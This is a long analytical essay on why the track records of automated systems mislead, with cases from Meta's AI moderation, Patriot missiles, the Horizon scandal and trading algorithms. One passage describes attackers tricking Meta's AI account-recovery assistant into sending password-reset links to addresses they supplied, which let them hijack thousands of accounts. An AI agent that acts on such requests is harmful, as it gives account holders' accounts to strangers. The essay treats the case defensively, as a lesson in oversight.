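The model makes 13% fewer mistakes overall, as in Meta's tests, but speakers of the smaller language face 50% more. A smaller group can fare even worse without changing the average. If the language accounted for only 1% of decisions, the model could get 30% of them wrong and still make 13% fewer mistakes overall, as long as its error rate in other languages was about 4.1%.

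The platform can avoid this trade by giving the model the larger languages and leaving the smaller one to people. The total then falls to 41,000 mistakes, fewer than with the model alone. So the average is a poor guide even for a company that cares only about the total, because it compares the model with the reviewers on the whole job, when the company could decide on each language separately.

To do that, it has to test each part separately. A random sample of 10,000 decisions would include only about 100 in a language with 1% of the posts. In those 100, reviewers with a 5% error rate would make about five mistakes and a model with a 7.5% rate would make seven or eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The platform would need to sample posts in small languages at a much higher rate than posts in large ones.

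Meta's EU report shows that the "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions the company later reversed, can vary greatly by language. For the first half of 2025, the rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. For ordinary Facebook posts, it was 10.7% in English, 20.6% in Spanish, 23.1% in Italian and 24.7% in Maltese. Even the lowest rate, 5.9% in Slovenian, was above the combined figure, presumably because that figure also covers Instagram and other kinds of content. These numbers predate the 2026 expansion, so they apply only to the older systems.

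Language models may well reduce it. Meta's new systems work in languages that 98% of people online speak, while its earlier ones covered about 80 languages. Where a platform had no reviewers who understood a language, even a mediocre model could be an improvement. But processing a language is much easier than judging its jokes and insults correctly. *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by the Oversight Board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), welcomes the potential benefits and urges Meta to publish how its models perform across different cultures and conflict zones. Publishing those results would help considerably to settle the disagreement between the company and its staff.

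The consequences of a mistake vary too. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* (2026), from APC, an association that campaigns on internet rights, argues that weak moderation in poorer countries can become a public safety issue. If a system misses a call to attack a minority, the victims may never have used the platform. In that case they can't appeal, so the platform's complaint figures would leave them out.

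### What appeals can measure

Appeals reveal a wrongful removal only if the user learns of it, thinks it is worth appealing, and gets a correct decision. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts in each of two languages. If 30% of users appeal in one and 3% in the other, and all of them win, the platform restores 300 posts in the first language and 30 in the second, even though it made the same number of errors in both. So Slovenian's low overturn rate could mean that the decisions were good or that few people challenged them.

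YouTube's figures for the spring of 2020 are consistent with anywhere from 161,000 to about 5.6 million wrongful video removals. The low estimate assumes that the only wrongful removals were the ones YouTube reversed, and the high estimate assumes that removals nobody appealed were wrong as often as those people did appeal. The true number is probably somewhere in between, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal, but the figures don't allow a narrower estimate.

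In Facebook's EU data for the first half of 2025, the ranking can change with the measure used. The percentages below are approximate because some complaints and restorations concerned earlier removals.

| Reason for removal | Share of removals appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of removals restored on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Spam | 3.6% | 27% | 1.0% |
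| Nudity and sexual activity | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Bullying and harassment | 23% | 17% | 4.0% |
| Hateful conduct | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |

Facebook did better on cybersecurity than on bullying when measured by the share of removals restored, but far worse when measured by the share of appeals that succeeded. Almost everyone who appealed a cybersecurity removal was right, so it is unclear how many of the 97% who did not appeal would have been right too. A fair number of them may have been spammers who expected to lose.

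A platform also learns little from appeals about violations it missed. Facebook's users can object when it leaves up a post they reported, and in the same period they did so 1.9 million times. Facebook then removed the post in about 10% of cases. But a post that appears only in a group whose members like it may never be reported.

Outside reviewers have the opposite problem, because they see only the disputes people bring to them. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes an independent body, certified under EU law, where users of Facebook, YouTube and other platforms can challenge moderation decisions. In its first reporting period, more than three-quarters of its decisions went against the platforms, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. Users won some of these cases by default because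 the platform never sent the content. People are also more likely to pursue cases they expect to win, so this doesn't mean platforms get three-quarters of their decisions wrong.

A better way to measure wrongful removals is to re-examine a random sample of removed posts, whether or not anyone complained. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company's reviewers label a sample of removed posts as violating or not, sometimes with a second reviewer and a third to break ties. "Precision" is the share that broke the rules, the same measure as the positive predictive value of a sepsis alert. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. In the third quarter of 2025, it was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, according to Social Media Today.

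About one in eleven of Facebook's removals is wrong, and that share has not risen noticeably as language models have taken over from people. This is the best public evidence in Meta's favour, and it makes a general collapse in accuracy unlikely. Meta has also presented the errors more flatteringly, as less than 0.1% of everything people post. Like the sepsis model's overall accuracy, that figure depends mostly on cases that were never in doubt. Meta's users produce hundreds of billions of posts a quarter, and 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million.

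Precision is a worldwide average, so it could hide a bad result in one language. It also covers only what Meta removed, and Meta does the labelling itself. A quarterly figure can also hide a brief problem. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug in late 2025 that very briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals, in a quarter when the rate of mistakes was otherwise steady.

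Appeals are more useful for detecting problems than for counting mistakes. If the share of successful appeals suddenly doubles after a platform changes its system, as it did at YouTube, something has probably gone wrong. Meta watches for such changes after it launches a new tool. This signal is less reliable if appealing gets harder at the same time, as some Meta employees say it has, or if a similar model helps decide the appeals, because that model may well misinterpret the same phrases.

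### Honest users and attackers

Meta wants AI to take over moderation in areas such as drug sales and scams, where people study a platform's systems and constantly change their tactics to defeat them. A model can adapt faster than a large workforce, but evidence about its performance also goes out of date faster. For example, a test run in March may cover tricks that scammers had abandoned by June.

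Meta's AI support assistant had a more serious form of this problem. Meta was already using AI to help people recover hacked accounts. Its *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reported that new hacks had fallen by more than 30% in a year, and that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada had risen by more than 30%. In March 2026 Meta made the assistant widely available and let it carry out some requests itself, including resetting passwords. It also began offering the assistant to people locked out of their accounts. Most users who gave feedback had been positive.

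From about 17 April, attackers used the AI recovery tool to take over other people's Instagram accounts. The tool was supposed to send a reset link only to the account's own email address, but because a check was missing, it would send the link to an address supplied by the person asking. Meta discovered the problem on 31 May. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the company notified at least 20,225 people. Accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, were protected.

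A long record with honest users would have given little warning of this. Suppose one honest request in 10,000 comes from an owner who has changed email providers and now uses an address the system doesn't recognise. In a million requests, that happens about 100 times. Each time, the missing check lets the rightful owner back in, so the fault is logged as a successful recovery with a grateful customer, which makes the system's record look better.

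An attacker makes that one-in-10,000 request every time, and anyone who finds a working method can repeat and share it. The assistant typically answers within five seconds. A human support agent who lacked the same check could also have been fooled, but the attackers would have had to deceive many different agents, some of whom might have become suspicious.

Meta said that the tool itself "functioned as intended" and that the fault lay in separate code, as quoted by Muncaster (2026) in *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts*. The distinction affects the repair, because ordinary software can check whether an address belongs to an account and should refuse the request if it doesn't, however persuasive the conversation has been. Training the model to be more suspicious would have been a poor substitute, since a model that refuses 99% of false requests would still let through an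 attacker who kept trying.

But the distinction is a weak defence of the decision to expand the tool's authority, because Meta gave the power to reset passwords to the model and the surrounding code together, and the combined system caused account holders to lose their accounts. As with the Therac-25's missing interlocks, the safety of the whole system was what mattered.

Meta switched the tool off, cancelled the outstanding reset links and promised to fix the check before relaunching the tool. Another million requests from honest users would provide almost no evidence that the repair works. Meta could learn much more by paying skilled people to try to break in.

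## Who caught the failures and who counted them

Nobody checked the decisions of Meta's account recovery tool, so its mistakes reached account holders directly. Most automated systems start with somebody checking their work, which can make a system's track record look better than its actual performance. The checker may correct errors before anyone counts them, and when an error gets through, whoever keeps the count may blame the operator rather than the system.

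### The record of a pair

Suppose the invoice program gets 2% of bills wrong, and the clerk who reviews its proposals catches 95% of the errors. In 10,000 bills the program makes 200 mistakes, the clerk corrects 190, and the company pays ten bills wrongly. The company's accounts show an error rate of 0.1%. If the director mistakes this for the program's own error rate and ends the reviews, the company's error rate rises twentyfold to 2%.

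The figure of 0.1% is accurate, but it describes the program and the clerk together. It is the program's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the clerk misses, and very different pairs can produce it:

| Program's error rate | Share the clerk catches | Visible error rate | Increase if reviews end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 50% | 0.1% | 2 times |
| 2% | 95% | 0.1% | 20 times |
| 10% | 99% | 0.1% | 100 times |

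Tesla's supervised miles have this problem, and so does a log of actions that an AI agent took with its user's approval.

A count of the clerk's corrections leaves out the errors that the clerk missed. The company can estimate those by planting errors of its own. If the clerk catches 76 of 100 planted errors and corrects 190 real ones, the program probably made about 250. The company can also have two clerks check the same bills separately. If the first finds 90 errors and the second finds 80, with 72 on both lists, the second clerk found 80% of the errors on the first clerk's list. If the second clerk also found 80% of all the errors, there were about 100. Both estimates will be too low if the real errors include good forgeries that hardly anyone would spot.

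### Ironies of automation

A clerk's catch rate can also fall as the program improves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about people who supervise machines in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, and Strauch explains her argument in a 2017 tribute with the same title. Designers automate a task because a machine does it better than a person, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. The operator rarely practises the task and gradually loses the skill, but has to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the task is hardest.

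Bainbridge suggested alarms, regular practice at manual control, and simulator training, but accepted that these had limits. Somebody has to notice if an alarm stops working, and a simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody has thought of.

Experiments support the concern about attention. Strauch cites research showing that people get worse at watching a display after about half an hour, and a study by Wickens and Kessel in which operators detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automatic one. People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, much as baggage screeners look for weapons. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

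Suppose a new version of the invoice program makes mistakes on 0.2% of bills instead of 2%. Errors now reach the clerk only about once in 500 bills, so the clerk starts to skim and catches only half of them. The company still pays 0.1% of its bills wrongly, even though the program has improved. The condition of "same safeguards" can therefore fail even when the same clerk still approves every bill.

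### Patriot's success in 1991

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. The US Army first used it in a major war in 1991, against Iraq's Scud missiles. That February, President George H. W. Bush announced that Patriot had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds. The Army later claimed success in about 70% of engagements in Saudi Arabia and 40% in Israel. In 1992 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of engagements. The Army had not collected the data needed to tell whether the other 91% had succeeded, but some outside analysts thought that Patriot had destroyed almost no warheads.

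Much of the dispute was about what to count as a success. Scuds often broke up as they fell, so an interceptor could hit part of the missile while the warhead kept falling. An Army general later told Congress that the president had used "intercepted" to mean that a Patriot and a Scud crossed paths in the sky.

A success rate per engagement also leaves out missiles that Patriot never fired at. On 25 February 1991, a battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours, and a small timing error in its software had grown so large that the battery lost track of an incoming Scud. The battery did not fire, and the Scud killed 28 American soldiers.

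### Friendly aircraft in 2003

Patriot's performance against missiles was much clearer in the 2003 US invasion of Iraq. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, found that Patriot batteries had fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The task force judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so.

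Nine successes out of nine are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 28% at 95% confidence, and the targets were easier than in 1991. *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) cites Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, who pointed out that Patriot had faced only missiles slower than Scuds and had not coped with Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. The task force agreed that the ballistic missiles were fairly slow and did not break up, but added that they were still somewhat demanding targets because of their short range and the coalition's wish to protect large areas.

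In the same weeks, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three crew members. The system had classified one as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes in on radar. In a third incident, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the system's radar in response.

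The task force identified three weaknesses:

- The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft, which sends them a coded question and waits for a coded answer, "performed very poorly".
- Batteries received little information from other radars and command posts, so a crew could be very much alone.
- Patriot's operation was largely automatic, and the Army had trained its crews to trust the software.

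The automatic design suited a war in which many missiles arrive at once and leave little time to think. In 2003 there were nine missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 per missile. Two of the 11 targets Patriot shot at, or 18%, were therefore friendly.

The same error rate can produce very different track records depending on the mix of traffic. Suppose Patriot mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile once in 20,000 sorties. In a war with 500 enemy missiles and 1,000 friendly sorties, it would shoot down, on average, one friendly aircraft for every 10,000 missiles it fired at. With 41,000 sorties and nine missiles, it would shoot down about two friendly aircraft. The sepsis alert in American hospitals had so many false alarms for a similar reason.

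### Why the crews did not stop it

In automatic mode Patriot fires unless someone stops it, while in semi-automatic mode a person has to give the order. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and an operator missed the error and confirmed the target.

Kahn and colleagues attribute this to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and critics said that training consisted of rote drills with little practice in judgement. The display probably made the problem worse. MIT Technology Review describes a screen whose icons show the computer's conclusions, and an operator who sees mainly conclusions has little reason to reject them. An Army briefing obtained by Government Executive also said that some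 air defence skills had "atrophied" (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003), much as Bainbridge would have predicted.

Kahn and colleagues also think that Patriot's success in 1991 encouraged crews to trust it without question. They call that success consistent, but the evidence from 1991 doesn't support this. If they are right about the effect on crews, an inflated record made people worse at catching the system's errors. That record probably wasn't the main reason for letting Patriot operate automatically, though, because a ballistic missile leaves so little time for a decision.

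The task force recommended more operator control, new software, displays and training, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The corridors seem especially useful because they would protect a pilot even if both the computer and its operator were wrong. Requiring operators to approve every shot would have done less, as the semi-automatic engagements showed.

The US Navy's similar system, Aegis, can also fire without a human order, but the Navy relies more on its people. According to Kahn and colleagues, several qualified sailors work on identifying a radar contact, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty and told them to have other aircraft look at any contact that didn't answer. If there was no time, they had to assume the contact was hostile. This practice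 keeps people familiar with the task, but it takes more staff and time, and assuming that a contact is hostile could kill a friendly crew.

Military testers still know more about machines than about the people supervising them. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and warns that an operator's presence doesn't guarantee oversight. It leaves open how well people can supervise these systems, a question that requires experiments with human subjects, which its collection of practices did not include.

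### Anomalies that everyone survived

The task force was not surprised that Patriot's identification equipment performed poorly, because the same thing had happened in many training exercises. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a lasting fix. One possible reason is that aircraft are not shot down when identification fails in an exercise.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this kind of process the *normalization of deviance*. She developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers had expected no hot gas to damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings. The shuttle had returned safely, so they studied the damage, concluded that it was acceptable and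 kept flying. Later flights brought more damage, which seemed more normal after each safe return. On a cold morning in January 1986 a joint failed, and seven astronauts died. Vaughan found that the engineers had mostly followed their organisation's rules, and had come to regard damage that at first alarmed them as routine.

The shuttle had returned safely from all 24 earlier flights. Counting only the flights on which the seals worked as designed would have given a much worse record. NASA could reply that a ring that eroded by a third of its radius and still held seemed to have a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, objected that the design allowed for no erosion. He argued that any erosion showed that the engineers did not understand the joint, so they could not know that the next ring would erode by only a third.

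An owner can guard against this by writing down beforehand what counts as a failure, including harmless events such as the blown fuses on the Therac-20. The owner can still decide that an anomaly is tolerable, but it stays in the record.

### Praising the machine and blaming the pilot

Failures can also disappear from a system's record because people attribute them to its operators. Madeleine Clare Elish and Tim Hwang's history of autopilots and cruise control, *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Data & Society), found that people remained responsible even as machines took over more of their work. In aviation, people credited automation for safer flying and blamed pilots for crashes. Elish later called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision.

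The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows how hard it can be to decide whether a failure counts against the crew or the automation. As Kahn and colleagues describe it, ice on parts of the aircraft led to inconsistent speed measurements, and the autopilot shut itself off. The crew then stalled the aircraft amid many warnings, and it fell into the Atlantic. Pilot error clearly contributed, but the autopilot had handed over control in the kind of conditions Bainbridge described, to pilots who rarely had to deal with them.

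A count of crashes under automatic control might leave out a crash in which the autopilot was off when the aircraft stalled. If an autopilot flies the easy parts and hands the difficult ones to the pilots, it will look safer than they are even if it is no better at either. Tesla partly avoids this problem by also counting collisions that happen just after a driver switches its system off.

### Horizon and the missing money

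The British Post Office began installing a computerised accounting system called Horizon in 1999, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry led by the retired judge Wyn Williams. The technology company Fujitsu supplied the system, which replaced paper accounts at about 14,000 branches. Subpostmasters ran most of these branches as small businesses. Computer Weekly's *Post Office Horizon scandal explained* reports that the number of subpostmasters with unexplained shortfalls rose suddenly after Horizon arrived.

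Horizon calculated how much money a branch should have, and the subpostmaster counted what was there. Suppose a customer paid in £1,000 and a fault made Horizon record the payment twice. Horizon's total would then be £1,000 too high, and an honest subpostmaster would seem to have lost or stolen the difference. The Post Office demanded the money and prosecuted many of those who could not explain the gap. Some subpostmasters made up shortfalls from their own savings, which balanced the accounts and hid the fault.

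In this way the Post Office could record a Horizon error as a crime by a subpostmaster. Each conviction then seemed to confirm that Horizon's figures had been right. The sudden rise in shortfalls should have raised doubts, because it was unlikely that so many people had turned dishonest just as their branches received new software.

Even a fairly reliable system could have produced many false accusations. Suppose that each year one subpostmaster in 1,000 steals a significant sum, and Horizon wrongly reports a significant shortfall at one branch in 1,000. Horizon would be free of such errors at 99.9% of branches, but across 14,000 branches there would be 14 thefts and 14 false shortfalls, so half of the people under suspicion would be innocent.

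Williams concluded that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the first version of Horizon could make such errors. Yet the Post Office maintained for as long as that version was in use that the system's data was always accurate (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry). About 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongfully prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. Williams also found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them. In 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds of the convictions with a single law.

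### The presumption that computers work

English law made the accusations harder to fight. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, the year the Post Office began installing Horizon. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't (*Computer evidence under scrutiny*, New Law Journal, 2025).

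The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, had recommended the repeal. It believed that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by incorrect data entry. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that this general claim about computers' track record was mistaken. Horizon's errors could be obvious in that the accounts did not balance, but they looked like theft.

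The change removed a safeguard and so expanded the authority of every computer in the country, regardless of its track record. A defendant could still rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault. But the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs, and a subpostmaster with £10,000 missing had no practical way to examine the software.

DIGIT reports that the government attributes the injustices to deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, and holds that a different presumption would not have prevented those failures. This is partly right, since a prosecutor who hid error logs might also have given a false assurance that the system worked. But under the old rule somebody would have had to give that assurance, and the defence could have questioned that person about known faults.

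Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the subject in January 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the House of Lords, proposed restoring section 69, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. In March she put forward a milder version that would have abolished the presumption but let courts accept unchallenged computer evidence. She withdrew it after the minister chose to address the problem through court rules instead.

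The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show that the committee approved draft rules for consultation with the peers who had taken part in the debate. It also discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer was working. Prosecutors use computer evidence in almost every trial, so this is a serious objection to restoring section 69, but a much weaker one to the March proposal. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the Lords that France, Germany and India have stricter requirements and that their criminal courts continue to function (Parallel Parliament).

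The draft rules would leave the presumption in place. They aim to make lawyers comply with existing conditions on hearsay, including proof that information a person supplied to a computer was accurate. That would do little about software that corrupts accurate information. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026), which came into force in October, did not include even these changes.

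In March, the first appeal over Capture, an earlier Post Office program that ran from floppy disks, was heading to the Court of Appeal. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer, complained that the Post Office was opposing it (Parallel Parliament). In July, the five remaining volumes of the inquiry's report were still "some months away" (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*).

### When the operator is wrong

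Operators do make mistakes, and attributing every failure to the machine would be just as misleading. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship with the Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues report that Aegis worked correctly and identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but that the crew reported a descending military one. The crew were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had received warnings of an attack. Some of the shortfalls at post offices must also have come from theft or miscounted cash.

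A fair record has to note separately whether the system was right and whether the person was. The cases so far include examples of every combination:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | A correct invoice that the clerk approves | The crew of the USS Vincennes |
| System wrong | Washington Metro operators who braked in time in 2005 | A Patriot operator who confirmed a false target |

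An owner who wants to remove the human check needs to know how often the person corrected the system's mistakes, because those cases will become failures. The owner also needs to know how often the person changed a correct decision to a wrong one, because those failures will stop.

Suppose that in 10,000 bills the clerk catches 190 of the program's 200 errors but also wrongly changes 50 correct proposals. The company ends up with 60 errors instead of the 200 it would have without the clerk. Now suppose the improved version makes 20 errors, and the clerk catches 10 of them but again wrongly changes about 50 correct proposals. The company still ends up with about 60 errors, but without the clerk it would have 20.

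In that case the record supports ending the reviews, unless some errors do much more harm than others. A clerk who wrongly rejects a bill may delay a payment by only a week, but one of the ten errors the clerk would have caught might be a large payment to a forger.

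## Limits on the size of a failure: trading algorithms

A trading algorithm is a program that chooses what to buy and sell or carries out a trader's orders. A single fault in one can be especially costly because it can repeat thousands of times before anyone notices. Financial firms and their regulators therefore limit the damage an algorithm can do, however good its record is.

An algorithm's operational authority has four main parts:

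- *Capital* is the money its owner and investors put behind it.
- *Leverage* is the size of its positions relative to that capital, which borrowing can increase.
- *Order limits* cap how much it may buy or sell at once.
- *Market access* determines whether its orders go straight to an exchange or pass through a broker's checks first.

Profits tend to increase the amount of money a trading algorithm controls, even if no one decides to increase it. An algorithm that earns 20% a year and reinvests everything trades about two and a half times as much after five years. A good record also attracts new investors, and lenders may offer larger loans against the bigger account.

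### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that traded shares by computer suffered sudden, unprecedented losses. According to press reports, some of the most consistently profitable such funds lost between 5% and 30% that month. The funds kept their trades secret, so *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) simulated a simple strategy of the same general type.

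Each day, the strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before. It also sells short an equal amount of those that did better, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. A rise or fall in the whole market has little effect because gains on one side offset losses on the other. The strategy makes money when the previous day's losers and winners move back towards each other.

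Leverage here is the total value of a fund's long and short positions divided by its capital. A fund with $100 million of capital that holds $100 million of shares and has sold another $100 million short has leverage of 2:1. If it makes $2 million, its return is 2%. With $25 million of capital behind the same positions, its leverage is 8:1 and the same profit is a return of 8%, but any loss would also be four times as large relative to its capital.

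Before trading costs, the strategy's average return at 2:1 fell from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, as more money and better technology competed for the same opportunities. Investors still expected the old returns, and managers typically used more leverage to provide them. Khandani and Lo calculated how much leverage a fund would have needed to match the strategy's 1998 return:

| Year | Average daily return at 2:1 | Leverage needed to match 1998 |
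|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 0.57% | 2.0 |
| 2000 | 0.44% | 2.6 |
| 2004 | 0.37% | 3.0 |
| 2006 | 0.15% | 7.8 |
| 2007 | 0.13% | 9.0 |

A fund that followed this path would have reported the same average return every year, even as its strategy got worse and its positions per dollar of capital grew to four and a half times their former size.

The simulation reproduced the week's losses:

| August 2007 | Return at 2:1 | Return at 8:1 |
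|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7th | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8th | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9th | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10th | +5.92% | +23.67% |

At 8:1 leverage, a fund that kept its positions would have finished Friday about 7% below its level on Monday evening, while one that sold everything on Thursday evening would have lost 25%. Many funds cut their positions before the recovery, some because they had exceeded limits set by their lenders.

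Khandani and Lo think the losses began when at least one large fund or bank trading desk quickly closed its positions, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. Its sales pushed down the prices of the shares it owned, and its purchases pushed up the prices of those it had sold short. Other funds held similar positions because they had studied the same historical data, often with the same commercial software. They lost money too, and reducing their positions moved prices further in the same directions.

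This evidence was indirect, and Khandani and Lo called their explanation tentative. Friday's rebound supports it, since prices would have been less likely to recover if the strategy had stopped working. In *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* (2011), Khandani and Lo later used transaction data and found that the trouble had begun in July, and that traders who normally stood ready to buy and sell suddenly withdrew capital starting on 8 August.

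If ten funds hold similar positions, ten good years at each provide little more evidence than ten good years at one. Each fund had also earned its record while the others were not all trying to sell, so no fund could have found the risk of them all selling at once in its own results. Outsiders could not easily add up the funds' positions because every fund kept its own secret.

The strategy even seemed to have passed a severe test in August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management suffered enormous losses. In simulation, the strategy showed no sign of stress during that month. Khandani and Lo suggest that in 1998 fewer firms combined this kind of share trading with the bond trading that had gone wrong, less money followed such strategies, and funds borrowed less. The same algorithm could therefore have faced a different operating domain in 2007,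 since that domain included the other algorithms in the market.

Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a bell curve, nobody should expect even one such move in the lifetime of the universe. It is much more likely that the funds' past returns gave a poor estimate of how large a loss could be.

### The flash crash

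On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports. Regulators traced the fall to a mutual fund company's algorithm, which was selling 75,000 contracts tied to the future value of the S&P 500 share index.

The company had told the algorithm to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to The Trade's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*. High-frequency traders, whose computers trade within fractions of a second, at first bought many of the contracts. As trading volume rose, the algorithm sold faster, and it sold about 35,000 contracts in less than 14 minutes. The 9% setting put no fixed limit on the speed of selling, because the amount it allowed rose with the volume,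 which the algorithm's own sales helped to increase.

The company had completed a sale of similar size within the previous year. In that sale, its algorithm also took account of price and time, people did some of the trading by hand, and the first 75,000 contracts took five hours to sell. That sale's success was therefore weak evidence of how the settings used in May would perform. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the regulators' explanation had not convinced everyone in the industry.

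### Limits that apply before a trade

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had already proposed a rule on trading limits in January 2010. Some brokers were letting customers send orders directly to exchanges under the broker's identity without checking the orders first, a practice known as "naked" access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives an example of the danger. A faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, will send $720 million of orders in two minutes.

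The commission adopted the market access rule that November, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. A broker with direct access to an exchange must:

- set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for its own trading, and reject orders that exceed them;
- reject orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size, or because they seem to be duplicates;
- make these checks automatically, before the orders reach the market;
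- keep control of the financial limits itself, rather than leave them to the customer;
- review the system at least once a year and have its chief executive certify that it complies.

Some firms wanted the limits to count only completed trades. The SEC refused because an algorithm can send many orders before the result of the first comes back. Suppose a customer with a $1 million limit sends 50 orders of $100,000 in a fraction of a second. A broker that counts orders would stop after ten, while one that counts only completed trades could let through all $5 million.

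A broker can use a customer's trading history to decide how high to set the limit, but even a perfect history doesn't exempt the customer from having one. Under the rule, the broker can raise the limit but must always keep one in place and enforce it automatically.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had been subject to the rule for a year when one of its systems failed. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

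The system split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which had once used a counter to stop sending child orders when the parent order was complete. The failure took nine years to develop:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program. It did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer tell when to stop.
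3. In July 2012, Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code reused a yes-or-no setting that had formerly switched on Power Peg.
4. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check.
5. On 1 August, customer orders with the setting switched on reached all eight servers. Seven processed them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders.

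In about 45 minutes, Knight's trading system turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. This left Knight with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion long and $3.15 billion short, and it lost more than $460 million.

Knight had a chance to prevent this, because an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled" between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Staff also had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, so once the trouble started, they looked for the cause while the system continued to trade. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and Power Peg then started on those servers too.

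Knight also had a limit that could have stopped the trading. Purchases and sales that its systems couldn't match to an unfilled customer order went into its 33 Account, which had a position limit of $2 million. But Knight had not connected this limit to the software that sent orders, so exceeding it had no effect. Senior staff saw large positions building up in the account when the market opened. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an automatic alert, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

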